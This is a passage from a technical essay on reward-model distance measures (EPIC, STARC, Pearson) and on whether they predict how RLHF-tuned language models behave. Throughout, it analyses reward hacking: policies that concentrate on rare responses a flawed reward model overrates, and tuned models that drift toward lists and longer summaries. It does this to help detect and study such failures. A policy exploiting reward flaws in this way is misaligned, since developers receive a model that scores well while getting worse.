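This alone doesn't lower the true score. Weighting a standard normal distribution by exp(score) moves its mean from 0 to 1, both inside and outside the class, so the tuned policy has an average true score of 1, the same as if it had trained on the true reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues prove a theorem that covers cases like this one. If the error is independent of the true score, neither has heavy tails and the true score has no upper limit, then the average true score grows without limit as β approaches zero.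 They think that real reward models violate the independence assumption.

If responses in the class are truly 5 points worse than the rest, while the learned reward still scores them 20 points higher, the distance on reference samples rises only from 0.010 to 0.0125. But the tuned policy's average true score is now −4, compared with 0 for the reference model and 1 for a policy tuned on the true reward.

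A comparison needs about 3 million reference samples to have a 95% chance of including even one flawed response. With 1,000 samples, it misses the flaw 99.9% of the time and gives a distance of exactly zero. Otherwise, the distance is about 0.28 or more. Mirage, the reward designed to break EPIC, had an unusually wide confidence interval under random coverage for the same reason, but a flaw this rare would usually produce no such warning.

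Best-of-16 would choose a flawed response at most 16 times in a million. A developer would have to draw about 700,000 samples per prompt for a flawed response to be chosen half the time.

More generally, a flawed class with reference probability q takes over more than half of the tuned policy when

bonus / β > ln(1/q)

If q is one in a million, ln(1/q) is 13.8. The bonus must then exceed 13.8 points at β = 1, but 0.7 is enough at β = 0.05. With a bonus of 0.7, the distance on reference samples would be about 0.0004.

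Even with a KL penalty, therefore, a small distance does not by itself guarantee low regret. At β = 1, a bonus of 33 points for one response in a trillion lowers the root-mean-square error from 0.02 to 0.00003, yet the tuned policy still puts more than 99% of its probability on those responses. Making them rarer and the bonus slightly larger can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. Limiting the range of the scores prevents this because it limits K. A small enough error then guarantees low regret, but the tolerable error shrinks exponentially as the range grows relative to β.

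Extremely rare flaws are harmless if the extra reward is modest. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, would score highly. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the average for outputs from Llama 2-chat, the reference model. But Llama 2-chat would produce that sequence with a probability of only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, so by the rule above, fine-tuning would favour it only if β were below about 0.0014. The concern is with flaws that are common enough to affect fine-tuning but unlikely to appear in an evaluation's sample.

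### What each kind of sample reveals

Nearly all samples from the tuned policy belong to the flawed class, so inspecting them would reveal it at once. But a distance computed on those samples can still be misleading, because if every response to a prompt receives the same bonus, centring removes the bonus as if it were a shift that depends only on the prompt.

The table gives the Pearson distance between the learned and true rewards in the example, for responses to one prompt. "Neutral" means the flawed responses are as good as the rest, and "bad" means they are 5 points worse.

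| Responses | Share with the flaw | Distance, neutral | Distance, bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Policy tuned with β = 2 | 2.2% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Policy tuned with β = 1 | 99.8% | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Half reference, half tuned with β = 1 | 49.9% | 0.49 | 0.96 |

If the bonus were 30 points instead of 20, the distance on samples from the policy tuned with β = 1 would be only about 0.005, because fewer than one response in ten million would lack the flaw. The distance on the mixture would still be about 0.5 in the neutral case. Mixing works because the sample then contains many responses with the bonus and many without it, so the distance reflects how the two rewards rank one group against the other. In the bad case the two rankings are opposite, and the distance is close to its maximum.

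### When reference samples are enough

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove in *Correlated Proxies* that a high correlation on reference samples guarantees something about the tuned policy if there is a suitable limit on how far the policy moves. They define reward hacking as occurring when a learned reward correlates with the true one under a base policy, but optimizing the learned reward produces a policy worse than the base policy.

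Let t be the true score and u the learned score, both standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on reference samples, and let c be their correlation. Then u = ct + e, where the remainder e has mean 0 and variance 1 − c² on reference samples.

How much can a new policy π raise the average of e? The change is the sum over all responses of e × (π − ρ), where ρ is the reference probability. Dividing and multiplying by √ρ turns each term into √ρ e × (π − ρ)/√ρ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits such a sum to the square root of the sum of ρe², which is 1 − c², times the sum of (π − ρ)²/ρ. The second sum is the chi-squared divergence of π from ρ, written χ². So the average of e rises by at most √((1 − c²)χ²), and rearranging gives

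gain in true score ≥ [gain in learned score − √((1 − c²)χ²)] / c

with both gains measured in standard deviations on reference samples.

Laidlaw and colleagues state the theorem for raw scores, but it also holds for scores centred within each prompt, because fine-tuning doesn't change which prompts people send. With centred scores, c is the correlation used to compute the pooled Pearson distance. When that distance is small, √(1 − c²) is about twice the distance, so the developer can be sure of an improvement if the gain in learned score exceeds roughly 2 × distance × √χ².

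For best-of-16, χ² is at most (16 − 1)²/(2 × 16 − 1), or about 7.3. If learned scores are normally distributed, choosing the best of 16 raises the expected learned score by 1.77 standard deviations. A distance of 0.1 then guarantees a true gain of at least 1.25 standard deviations. Once the distance reaches about 0.35, no gain is guaranteed.

In the rare-flaw example, by contrast, χ² is about 2.7 million. Although the correlation is 0.9998, the bound allows the true score to fall by 12 standard deviations.

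The true score may well rise even when the bound guarantees no improvement. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct examples in which some policy improves on the reference model under both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

### Why a KL limit is weaker

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/ρ over the policy's responses, whereas χ² averages π/ρ itself and subtracts 1. A response that is a million times as likely under π as under ρ therefore adds 13.8 times its probability under π to the KL divergence, but a million times that probability to χ². Moving probability p onto a class of responses that had a much smaller probability q adds roughly p ln(p/q) to the KL divergence and p²/q to χ².

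A policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is within best-of-16's limit of about 1.8 nats could put 16% of its probability on a class of responses that the reference model produces one time in a million. If its χ² divergence were also limited to best-of-16's value of 7.3, it could put at most 0.27% there.

If a reward model's errors have heavy tails, a KL limit gives no protection. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high learned reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the reference model produces a response with a score of 1,000 one time in a billion. A policy that produces such responses one time in a thousand raises the average score by one point. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.013 nats, but its χ² divergence is 1,000. If the reference model produces a score of t one time in t³, a policy that produces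 it one time in t gains the same point. As t grows, the policy's KL divergence approaches zero while its χ² divergence keeps growing.

The scores that Kwa and colleagues measured mostly looked light-tailed, including Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model. But samples of that size give little information about responses as rare as one in a million.

χ² is also always at least e^KL − 1, so at a KL divergence of 10 nats it is at least 22,000, and its square root is at least about 148. A gain of 3 standard deviations in the learned score would then guarantee any improvement only if the distance were below about 0.01. At 20 nats, the distance would have to be below 0.0001. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues is useful for best-of-n and light fine-tuning, but it can't guarantee improvement for a policy that has moved as far as RLHF often moves one.

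"Correlated Proxies" proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on √χ². Its RLHF experiment used a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, both medians over five seeds. The difference of 0.13 is about half the standard deviation of the KL results, so this is weak evidence for preferring χ² with language models. The two penalties differ more clearly in how heavily they penalize rare responses than in the rewards they achieved here.

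### Twenty-five reward models with the same accuracy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models can differ when the preference data don't distinguish them. They pretrained the T5 language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

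The reward models differed much more when used to choose among samples from the starting policy. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose the same summary 40% of the time from 16 candidates and 26% of the time from 64. For two models with the same pretraining seed, the figures were 57% and 43%.

Much of this disagreement existed before any optimization, although Eisenstein and colleagues attribute it to distribution shift. With only two candidates, models with different pretraining seeds chose different summaries 22% of the time. This is the share of same-prompt pairs that they ordered differently, which is one of the distances that suit best-of-n. Their equal accuracy hid this disagreement, because two models can each be right 71% of the time and still make many of their mistakes on different pairs.

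The scores of the chosen summaries support the same conclusion. Choosing the best of two raised the score by 0.64 under the reward model used to choose, but by only 0.49, or 76% as much, under models with other pretraining seeds. For the best of 64, the gains were 2.21 and 1.68, again a ratio of 76%. Normally distributed scores with a fixed correlation of about 0.76 would produce this constant ratio. In the other combinations of size and task with preference data, the ratio fell by at most about three percentage points between the smallest and largest n. So for best-of-n with n up to 64, a distance computed on ordinary reference samples would have predicted most of the disagreement.

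RLHF moved the policy much further. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, most with a small KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining seeds. Some of this drop may be only because a tuned policy's summaries are more alike and therefore harder to rank.

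Better evidence comes from a larger evaluation model. On a dialogue task, Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on individual reward models of the smallest size. As they lowered the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.05 and then 0.025, the average score from the evaluation model fell from 1.43 to 1.03 and then −0.35. At 0.025, policies trained on the average score of five reward models with different pretraining seeds scored 1.22. The evaluation model had trained on the same preference data, so it may have missed some flaws. A separately trained language model, used as a judge, found more reward hacking.

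All five reward models shared some errors. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. After RLHF, they made up roughly half of the responses from policies trained on three of the five reward models, and from the policy trained on the average of all five. In the summarization task, summaries became about twice as long after RLHF. If learned reward models share an error, comparing them only with each other will not reveal it, because the distance between them stays small whichever responses it is computed on. Finding the error requires human judgments or a reward model trained on different data.

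### More data from the same place

Collecting more preferences on the reference model's responses doesn't solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that if a reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, the best fit depends on which responses the data cover. With unlimited data from the reference model, training finds the reward model that best fits that model's responses. Once the policy has changed, a different reward model would fit the new responses better, so the procedure may never reach the best policy.

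For example, suppose the quality of a response rises with length up to 200 words and then falls, as −((words − 200)/100)². Reference responses are mostly between 50 and 150 words, spread evenly. The best straight line through their scores has a correlation of 0.99 with the true score, which gives a distance of 0.06. But the line keeps rising by 2 points per 100 words at any length, so it predicts a score of about 7 for a 500-word response whose true score is −9. Adding more labelled responses with the same spread of lengths would not change the line.

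*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an error bound. One term of the bound depends on the reward model's training error and on a coverage coefficient, which measures the mismatch between the training data and the policy's responses. More preference data can reduce the training error, but reducing the mismatch requires data closer to the policy's responses. The analysis doesn't derive how many labels to use for each.

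### Measuring again as the policy changes

A reward does not always fail when the policy's answers shift during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on scores from a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers used an answer key to check the judge on all 25,600 answers the policy gave during a run. The average score stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, with no sign of reward hacking. This was a short run on questions with checkable answers, which is probably a favourable case.

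In the same experiment, 57% of the groups of eight answers to one question contained only right answers or only wrong ones. A distance from the ground truth computed within each prompt can't measure anything in such groups, so the number of useful prompts can be much smaller than the number sampled.

Most tasks have no answer key. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores during training, disagreement among verifiers, and examples with an unusually high reward but weak independent support. It also recommends testing whether the policy improves on measures other than the reward model used to train it.

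Checking during training takes fairly little extra compute if the training run will happen anyway, because the run already generates and scores the responses and a second reward model only has to score some of them again. Mixing the run's responses with reference samples keeps a flaw detectable even if it spreads to nearly every response the run produces.

In the rare-flaw example, a policy tuned with β = 4 shows the flaw in only 0.015% of its responses, so 200 samples have about a 3% chance of including it. At β = 2, the share is 2.2%, and 200 samples are almost certain to reveal the flaw while 98% of the output is still unaffected. A developer who checked at β = 4 and then went straight to β = 1 would probably have no warning. Lowering β in small steps and checking after each one catches the flaw while it is still rare.

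This makes distances less attractive for choosing among reward models before training. Comparing ten reward models on the responses that each would encourage requires training ten policies, which EPIC, DARD and STARC were meant to avoid. Samples from a single tuned policy can help with all ten comparisons, but they mainly reveal the flaws of the reward model used to train it. Finding a flaw in one of the other nine requires searching for responses that score highly under that model.

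Best-of-n sampling can search for flaws with less compute than full training runs. One can draw 64 responses to each prompt from the reference model, select the response that each reward model scores highest, and compute the distances on a mixture of the selected responses and ordinary samples. This needs no training, and all ten reward models can score the same responses. It finds flaws up to 64 times as rare as ordinary sampling does, so it would catch a flaw that affects one response in 10,000 but not one in a million. A short training run for each of the few reward models that pass could find rarer flaws, with much less compute than ten full runs.

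## Whether the distances predict how fine-tuned models differ

In the PointMaze experiment, EPIC distance separated the learned rewards that trained good policies from those that trained bad ones. A limited search found no study that computes EPIC, DARD or STARC on reward models for text, so the evidence for language models has to come from similar studies.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing this in *Insights from the Inverse*. They fine-tuned small language models with a known reward for avoiding toxic language, tried to recover that reward from the tuned models' outputs, and then fine-tuned new models on the recovered rewards. Their experiment had nearly everything needed to test a distance, but they compared the rewards by classification accuracy and similar measures instead.

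With the 70-million-parameter model, a well-recovered reward classified 84% of test sentences correctly. Training on it cut the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, about the same as training on the original reward (6.7%). A badly recovered reward classified 50% correctly, and training on it raised the probability to 16.5%. The results for the 410-million-parameter model are less informative, because even training on the original reward lowered the probability only from 23.7% to 22.2%.

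A distance might have revealed more about the bad reward. Its average scores for toxic and non-toxic sentences were about 406 and 407 (the paper is unclear about which is which), with standard deviations of about 1. If the scores were roughly normal, the same class scored higher in about 80% of pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic sentence, so the reward did distinguish the two classes. But a cut-off near zero would put all the sentences in one class and give an accuracy of 50%. The rise in toxicity suggests that the reward scored toxic sentences higher. Correlation ignores the 400-point shift, so it would have shown whether the reward was uninformative or reversed.

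### Rewards from vision-language models

A vision-language model can score how well an image matches a description, so it can reward a robot for reaching a goal that someone describes in words. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* compares such scores with a true reward of 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere. The correlation that determines the EPIC distance is then

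√(p(1 − p)) × (average score in goal states − average score elsewhere) / σ

where p is the share of goal states in the coverage distribution and σ is the standard deviation of all the scores.

The paper says the quality of the policy trained on these scores depends entirely on this correlation. That can't be quite right, because p, the fraction of states that are goal states, affects the correlation but not the policy. Suppose scores average 2 points higher in goal states than elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The EPIC distance is then 0.38 if half of the states are goal states and 0.63 if one in a hundred is, so comparing EPIC distances between tasks makes little sense unless goal states are about equally common in both samples.

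Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) compared distances within each task in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a vision-language reward model while a policy was learning from it, using known features of the task instead of the true reward. For example, a pole that leans 15 degrees to the left should earn the same reward as one that leans 15 degrees to the right. The table gives the EPIC distance from the true reward before and after fine-tuning.

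| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Reach (moving a robot arm to a target) | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| ReposeCube (turning a cube in a robot hand) | 0.296 | 0.261 |

The distance fell in all four tasks, and the policies learned faster than with the unadjusted reward model. This is the expected result if the distance predicts how well policies learn, but agreement in direction across four tasks is weak evidence. The adjustment also smooths the scores, which could speed up learning even if it doesn't bring the reward closer to the true one. In addition, the reward model kept changing during training, so each policy learned from a series of rewards, while the distance describes only one saved version.

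### A null result

A much larger comparison, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), found almost no relationship between EPIC distance and performance. In it, a language model writes reward functions as code for simulated robots. After policies have trained on these rewards, the language model revises the code based on their results, without access to the reference reward that comes with the environment.

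The researchers computed the EPIC distance between the best reward from each round and the reference reward. They did this for four design methods on 14 tasks, with ten runs of five rounds each, which gave up to 2,800 rewards. They then correlated the distances with the rank of each policy's benchmark score within its task. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was −0.08 for the ten robot-arm tasks and +0.08 for the four movement tasks. On single tasks, it ranged from −0.4 to +0.4.

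The rewards were still much closer to the reference than random rewards were. Their average distances were 0.2 to 0.3 for the robot arm, against 0.65 for random rewards, and 0.3 to 0.45 for the movement tasks, against 0.74. EPIC therefore separated sensible rewards from random ones but did not help rank the sensible ones. There were signs of the same problem in PointMaze, where the two good learned rewards had clearly different distances but almost equal returns.

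Several features of the study could have hidden a real relationship:

- **Only winners counted.** Most methods wrote eight rewards per round, and the analysis included only the best. In one round that the paper illustrates, success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. But selection alone probably can't explain the result. If distance and score were normally distributed with a correlation of −0.5 among all candidates, the correlation among the best of each eight would still be about −0.33.
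- **Many policies were near the maximum score.** On six of the ten robot-arm tasks, the established methods had little room to improve, so ranks there were partly luck. The movement tasks used measures such as distance travelled, and the correlation was no better.
- **Coverage was narrow.** All the transitions came from a competent policy. A reward can agree with the reference along a successful route and still lead a beginner somewhere else. Mirage had a distance of only about 0.00005 on expert transitions, yet it trained terrible policies.
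- **Training stopped early.** The researchers used the benchmark score to decide when to stop. They note that this affects which reward each round keeps, not how EPIC is computed. But it also affects the outcome that EPIC is supposed to predict. If training ends while a policy is doing well, a flaw that it would have exploited later never shows up.
- **The reference reward was not the benchmark's goal.** For the robot arm, the reference pays at every step for reaching, grasping and placing, but the benchmark counts an episode as a success if the arm meets the goal at any single step. A reward that matched the benchmark perfectly would therefore be some distance from the reference.

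The most basic explanation may be that EPIC ignores shaping on purpose. Designing a reward for a robot is largely shaping, and when training is short, shaping can determine whether the robot learns the task. Two rewards at distance zero can then produce very different policies. A similar problem occurs in language models when reward variance is low, because training can still be slow even if the reward model ranks every response correctly.

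Narrow coverage and short training seem the most likely causes, but the study didn't vary them, so it can't show how much each contributed. It is still evidence against computing EPIC on examples of good behaviour and choosing the reward with the smallest distance.

### Judging a reward model by the language model it trains

The obvious alternative to measuring distances is to fine-tune a language model with each reward model and see which tuned model is best. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) call this the ultimate test in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Users interact only with the tuned model, and its performance also reflects everything that a distance might miss, such as rare flaws, the scale of the scores and the speed of learning.

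Frick and colleagues ran this test by fine-tuning one language model with each of several reward models and putting the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. They checked which quick measurements of the reward models predicted the votes. Scores on *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, were poor predictors, and among top reward models, higher scores went with worse results after training.

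Accuracy is closely related to the distance that suits best-of-n, which is the share of pairs ordered differently. A reward model that agrees with the labels on 80% of pairs orders the other 20% differently from the labellers. So a distance from human judgment, computed on a standard set of responses, predicted the opposite of what happened.

The choice of responses is a plausible reason. Frick and colleagues point out that benchmark builders often create the worse response by spoiling a good one or altering the prompt. During fine-tuning, however, a reward model has to compare several responses that the same language model produced without such interference. Their own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, therefore includes 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, all from one language model and with answers that a program can check. It also includes 16,038 human votes on pairs of responses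 from different models.

Results on these data vary a lot by subject. The reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward picked the right answer in 73% of pairs on a set of mathematics problems, but in only 44% on a set of programming problems, which is worse than guessing. Several reward models selected worse programming answers as the number of candidates grew. Anyone computing a distance should therefore use the prompts on which the language model will train, since an average over other subjects could hide such a difference.

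Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark where a reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. They tested over 100 reward models and report that scores correlate strongly with results after best-of-n sampling, but they describe the benchmark only as a helpful signal for PPO. This fits the theory, since best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks ordinary samples, while PPO can move the policy to responses that the benchmark doesn't contain.

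They also found that a reward model works best when it is built on a language model from the same family as the policy, and that PPO results can be much worse otherwise. Distances compare only scores, but scores are also nearly all that fine-tuning uses from a reward model. (The exception is that some developers start PPO's value network, which predicts future reward, from a copy of the reward model.) If family matters through the scores, the difference must appear in the scores of responses that the policy produces, so a distance computed on those responses could detect it, while one computed on a benchmark of answers from 20 other language models might miss it.

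One part of *RewardBench 2* also measures the size of score differences. For questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, it checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" would push the language model to answer "red" every time. That gap would affect a correlation of scores but not accuracy alone.

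*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a more recent benchmark that tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, provides only weak evidence. Its ranking of reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their ranking after best-of-n and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. Two other benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. All these values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be with six reward models. With only six, a correlation of 0.37 or higher would occur by chance about one time in four. The paper also reports a score above 0.91 on NDCG, another measure of ranking quality, but the other two benchmarks score about 0.66 to 0.70 on it with almost no rank correlation, so NDCG seems to give fairly high scores here even to poor rankings.

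These studies measure only whether a better reward model trains a better language model. Testing a distance between two reward models also requires measuring how differently the two tuned models behave, because they can be equally good and still behave differently, for example if one is cautious and the other is concise. Similarly, the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues had almost equal accuracy but often chose different summaries.

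### How much of the result comes from the optimizer

The main objection to policy-based testing is that a trained policy reflects the optimizer as well as the reward. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) makes this objection and adds that a flawed reward model can look good if the policy exploits the flaw and earns a high return.

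The strength of this reply depends on why someone is testing. A developer who wants the best model from a fixed training procedure can reject a reward model that works badly with it, without knowing whether the reward or the procedure is at fault. But a developer who wants to repair a reward model, reuse it with another language model or publish it for others needs to know whether the problem is in the reward.

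Training several policies with each reward model shows how much of a difference is due to the random seed, but it doesn't remove systematic effects, such as a KL penalty that is too strong for one reward model's scale in every run. Best-of-n avoids both problems because it has no optimizer, so any difference between what two reward models select from the same large set of samples comes from their scores.

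Frick and colleagues argue that choosing the best of 32 samples moves a language model's output about as far as PPO does. But the KL divergence of best-of-32 from the original model is at most 2.5 nats, so this can only be true of fairly light training. Best-of-n is therefore a good first test, but it can't replace a long PPO run that makes rare responses common.

### Doing without a true reward

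Yu and colleagues recommend distances for cases where the data include true rewards. For most text, there aren't any. Wang and colleagues consider this a serious limit on EPIC, DARD and STARC, and propose a method that needs only pairs of better and worse behaviour. It is called the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), and it works as follows:

1. From the better examples, estimate how good each action is if an expert takes over afterwards.
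2. Train a policy to imitate the worse examples.
3. Improve this policy step by step, each time multiplying the probability of an action by exp(advantage/α), where the advantage comes from step 1 and α controls the size of the change. This is the same kind of reweighting that a KL penalty produces. In theory, each policy is better than the last.
4. Rank the policies by their average return under the reward being tested, and compute the Spearman correlation with the order in which they were made.

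The policies need some training, but the same set can be used for any number of reward models. Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on a grid puzzle, where an agent must fetch a key and open a door, and on a simulated running robot. A good reward should have a PPAC close to 1 and a STARC distance close to 0.

| Reward | Puzzle: STARC | Puzzle: PPAC | Robot: STARC | Robot: PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.99 |
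| True reward, shaped | 1.32 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| With a small bonus for a second goal | 1.66 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| With a large bonus for a second goal | 1.73 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Constant (puzzle) or random (robot) | 1.60 | −0.94 | 1.89 | −0.93 |

PPAC puts the rewards in the intended order in both tasks. STARC fails, most obviously by giving a large distance between the shaped reward and the true one, which should be zero. Wang and colleagues treat this as a contradiction of STARC's theory, but estimation error is a more likely cause. Skalse and colleagues got a distance of 0.90 for a shaped copy when they estimated STARC in Reacher. Wang and colleagues also object that STARC is unbounded, which is wrong for the standard version. If the same norm is used to normalize the rewards and to measure their difference, the distance can't exceed 2, and no value in the table does.

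In the puzzle, a constant reward gets a PPAC score of −0.94, as if it were almost the opposite of the true reward, even though it rewards every step equally. This is probably because better policies finish sooner and so collect the constant fewer times. PPAC's claimed invariance to constant shifts fails when episodes differ in length, and a per-token bonus causes the same problem in text.

PPAC would also fit text poorly because it assumes that all the better examples come from one expert who behaves optimally. In preference data, the better response may come from any of several language models and be only slightly less bad than the other. Frick and colleagues already apply a simpler version of the idea to text. They use each reward model to rank 20 existing language models and compare the result with the ranking from human votes, which needs no extra training. But a reward model can rank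 20 ordinary language models correctly and still have a flaw that only fine-tuning would expose. Wang and colleagues accept a similar limit for PPAC, since a high score gives no information about behaviour unlike the examples.

Questions with checkable answers have a true reward, or at least a good substitute for one. The formula for vision-language models also applies to them if right answers replace goal states and each prompt is calculated separately. The responses that Frick and colleagues collected would be enough to compute these distances for any public reward model.

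The missing true reward is less of an obstacle than Wang and colleagues suggest. Researchers need it to say which of two reward models is better, but they can compute the distance between the two without it, and check whether that distance predicts how differently two language models behave after each is trained on one of them. Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing learned rewards with each other for this reason.

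### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would fine-tune one language model with many reward models, and check whether distances computed beforehand predict how far apart the tuned models end up. Twelve reward models would give 66 pairs. Most should be ordinary reward models that differ in training data, size or pretraining seed, and all of them should stay in the analysis, including the bad ones. A few should be altered copies of another model in the set:

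- a copy with all scores multiplied by five;
- a copy with a different constant added at each prompt;
- a copy with a large bonus for some rare kind of response.

The first two should train the same policy as the original at the same KL divergence, so any difference between them measures training noise. The third tests whether the distances can detect a rare flaw.

Before training, the researchers would compute and publish three candidate distances: the pooled Pearson distance after within-prompt centring, the version that standardizes each prompt separately, and the share of response pairs that the two reward models order differently. They should compute each distance on responses from a preference dataset, on samples from the reference model, and on a mixture of those samples with the responses that each reward model selects from 64. The raw correlation and the difference in benchmark accuracy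 would serve as baselines.

They would then train a policy with each reward model using three seeds, for 36 runs in total, and save the policy when its KL divergence from the reference model reaches 2, 5 and 10 nats. Without this matching, two policies might differ only because one had moved further from the reference model. They would not use a benchmark score to decide when to stop. A smaller set of runs with a fixed β could test the unnormalized distance, which is meant for that case.

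The outcome to predict is the KL divergence between the tuned policies. It is easy to estimate in both directions without a true reward, because both policies are language models and assign an exact probability to any response.

Theory even predicts the size of the result in a simple case. Suppose the two reward models' scores for reference samples are jointly normal at each prompt. The tuned policy for r₁ then has a KL divergence of Var(r₁)/2β₁² from the reference model, and the divergence between the two tuned policies is Var(r₁/β₁ − r₂/β₂)/2. If both policies are at an average of κ nats from the reference model, r₁/β₁ and r₂/β₂ each have an average variance of 2κ. With a correlation of c between the centred scores, the average variance of their difference is 4κ(1 − c). Since the squared Pearson distance D² is (1 − c)/2, this gives

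KL between the tuned policies = 2κ(1 − c) = 4κD²

If two fine-tuned policies are each 2 nats from the reference model, a distance of 0.1 between their reward models predicts a divergence of 0.08 nats between the policies, and a distance of 0.3 predicts 0.72 nats. Two unrelated reward models, at a distance of 0.71, should give policies 4 nats apart.

Real scores won't be exactly normal, and departures from the formula would be informative. If pairs of reward models at almost zero distance still give clearly different policies, the cause is either training noise or a flaw that doesn't show up in the sampled responses, and comparing seeds would show which. If the formula works at 2 nats and fails at 10, the distances are useful only for light fine-tuning. If the mixture of responses predicts better than plain reference samples, the main problem is coverage, which developers can partly fix. An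 extra comparison with best-of-n would show how well the distances predict policy differences when there is no training.

The 66 pairs share only 12 reward models, so they aren't 66 independent observations. To test whether a relationship could be due to chance, one can shuffle which reward model goes with which set of policies and count how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as strong. It would also help to report the correlation separately for pairs less than about 0.3 apart, because a high correlation over all pairs could come mostly from a few terrible reward models that developers rarely need help to reject.
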